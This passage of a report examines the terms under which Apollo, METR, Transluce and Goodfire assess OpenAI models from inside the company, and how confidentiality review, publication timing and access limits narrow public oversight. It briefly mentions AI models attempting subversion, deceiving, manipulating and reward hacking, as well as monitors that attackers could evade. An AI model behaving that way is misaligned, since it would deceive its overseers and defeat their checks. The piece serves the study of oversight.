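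| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings, under OpenAI's publication rules |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the model's internals | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

Apollo's part is the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look for attempts at subversion in training, tests and internal use, and examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal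 merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

METR's access includes versions of the model saved during the run, records of the model's behaviour and reports from OpenAI's misalignment monitors. METR chooses its own priorities within the agreed run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a further test of the monitors.

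Goodfire is the only one of the four whose assignment centres on interpretability. Its researchers will use their own platform to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help. He also relates a report that OpenAI approached Goodfire about an acquisition, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it stayed independent. The arrangement is good for interpretability on frontier models but weaker as independent oversight, because Goodfire will be helping to improve the training it assesses.

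Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement that gives Transluce staff six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff can read the models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for computing and decides on requests for further access, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says the arrangement does not amount to "employee-like" access.

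The rule about internal models could keep serious findings out of public reports. Suppose Transluce examines four released models and one internal model, and finds a serious weakness only in the tests of the internal one. Its public report could describe the four, but not that result. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the unredacted findings, so someone with authority over OpenAI would learn of the weakness, but outside researchers could not check it.

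Critics have focused on the assessors' contact with OpenAI's staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says employees can point out what an assessor has missed. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

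Review before publication can remove evidence without changing the conclusions. In its review of OpenAI's tests of the open gpt-oss models, METR (2025) discussed how OpenAI responded to one of METR's recommendations, and had compared a published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost a detail that would have helped them judge OpenAI's response. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

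The timing of publication is another limit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is common practice for security flaws, because publishing them too early helps attackers. For a finding about a model's motives, a delay could also keep the public from learning of a problem until the company has released a newer model.

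### What remains closed

Most researchers will never work inside a lab, and the embedded assessments don't give them the material they need to repeat the work. They can't read the activations of Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's leading models, inspect their training data, or compare snapshots of a model from before and after its behaviour changed. They also lack access to the raw reasoning that Transluce and METR had to negotiate for, and to the real user traffic that companies test their monitors on.

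Companies have legitimate reasons to protect some of this. User conversations are private, weights are valuable to thieves, and a detailed description of a monitor can help attackers evade it. But the restrictions also mean that only one organization can check important claims. If Goodfire reports that a feature inside an OpenAI model predicts sabotage, another group can look for a similar feature in an open model, but it can't test whether Goodfire was right about the original.

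Developers could narrow this gap without publishing the weights of their current models. They could run outside researchers' experiments on the private model and return only the measurements both sides agreed on beforehand. They could also publish the activations for a fixed set of harmless prompts, or release an older model and its snapshots once it is no longer commercially important. A researcher with a good probe for hint-driven reasoning could then test it on a frontier model without being hired by the developer.
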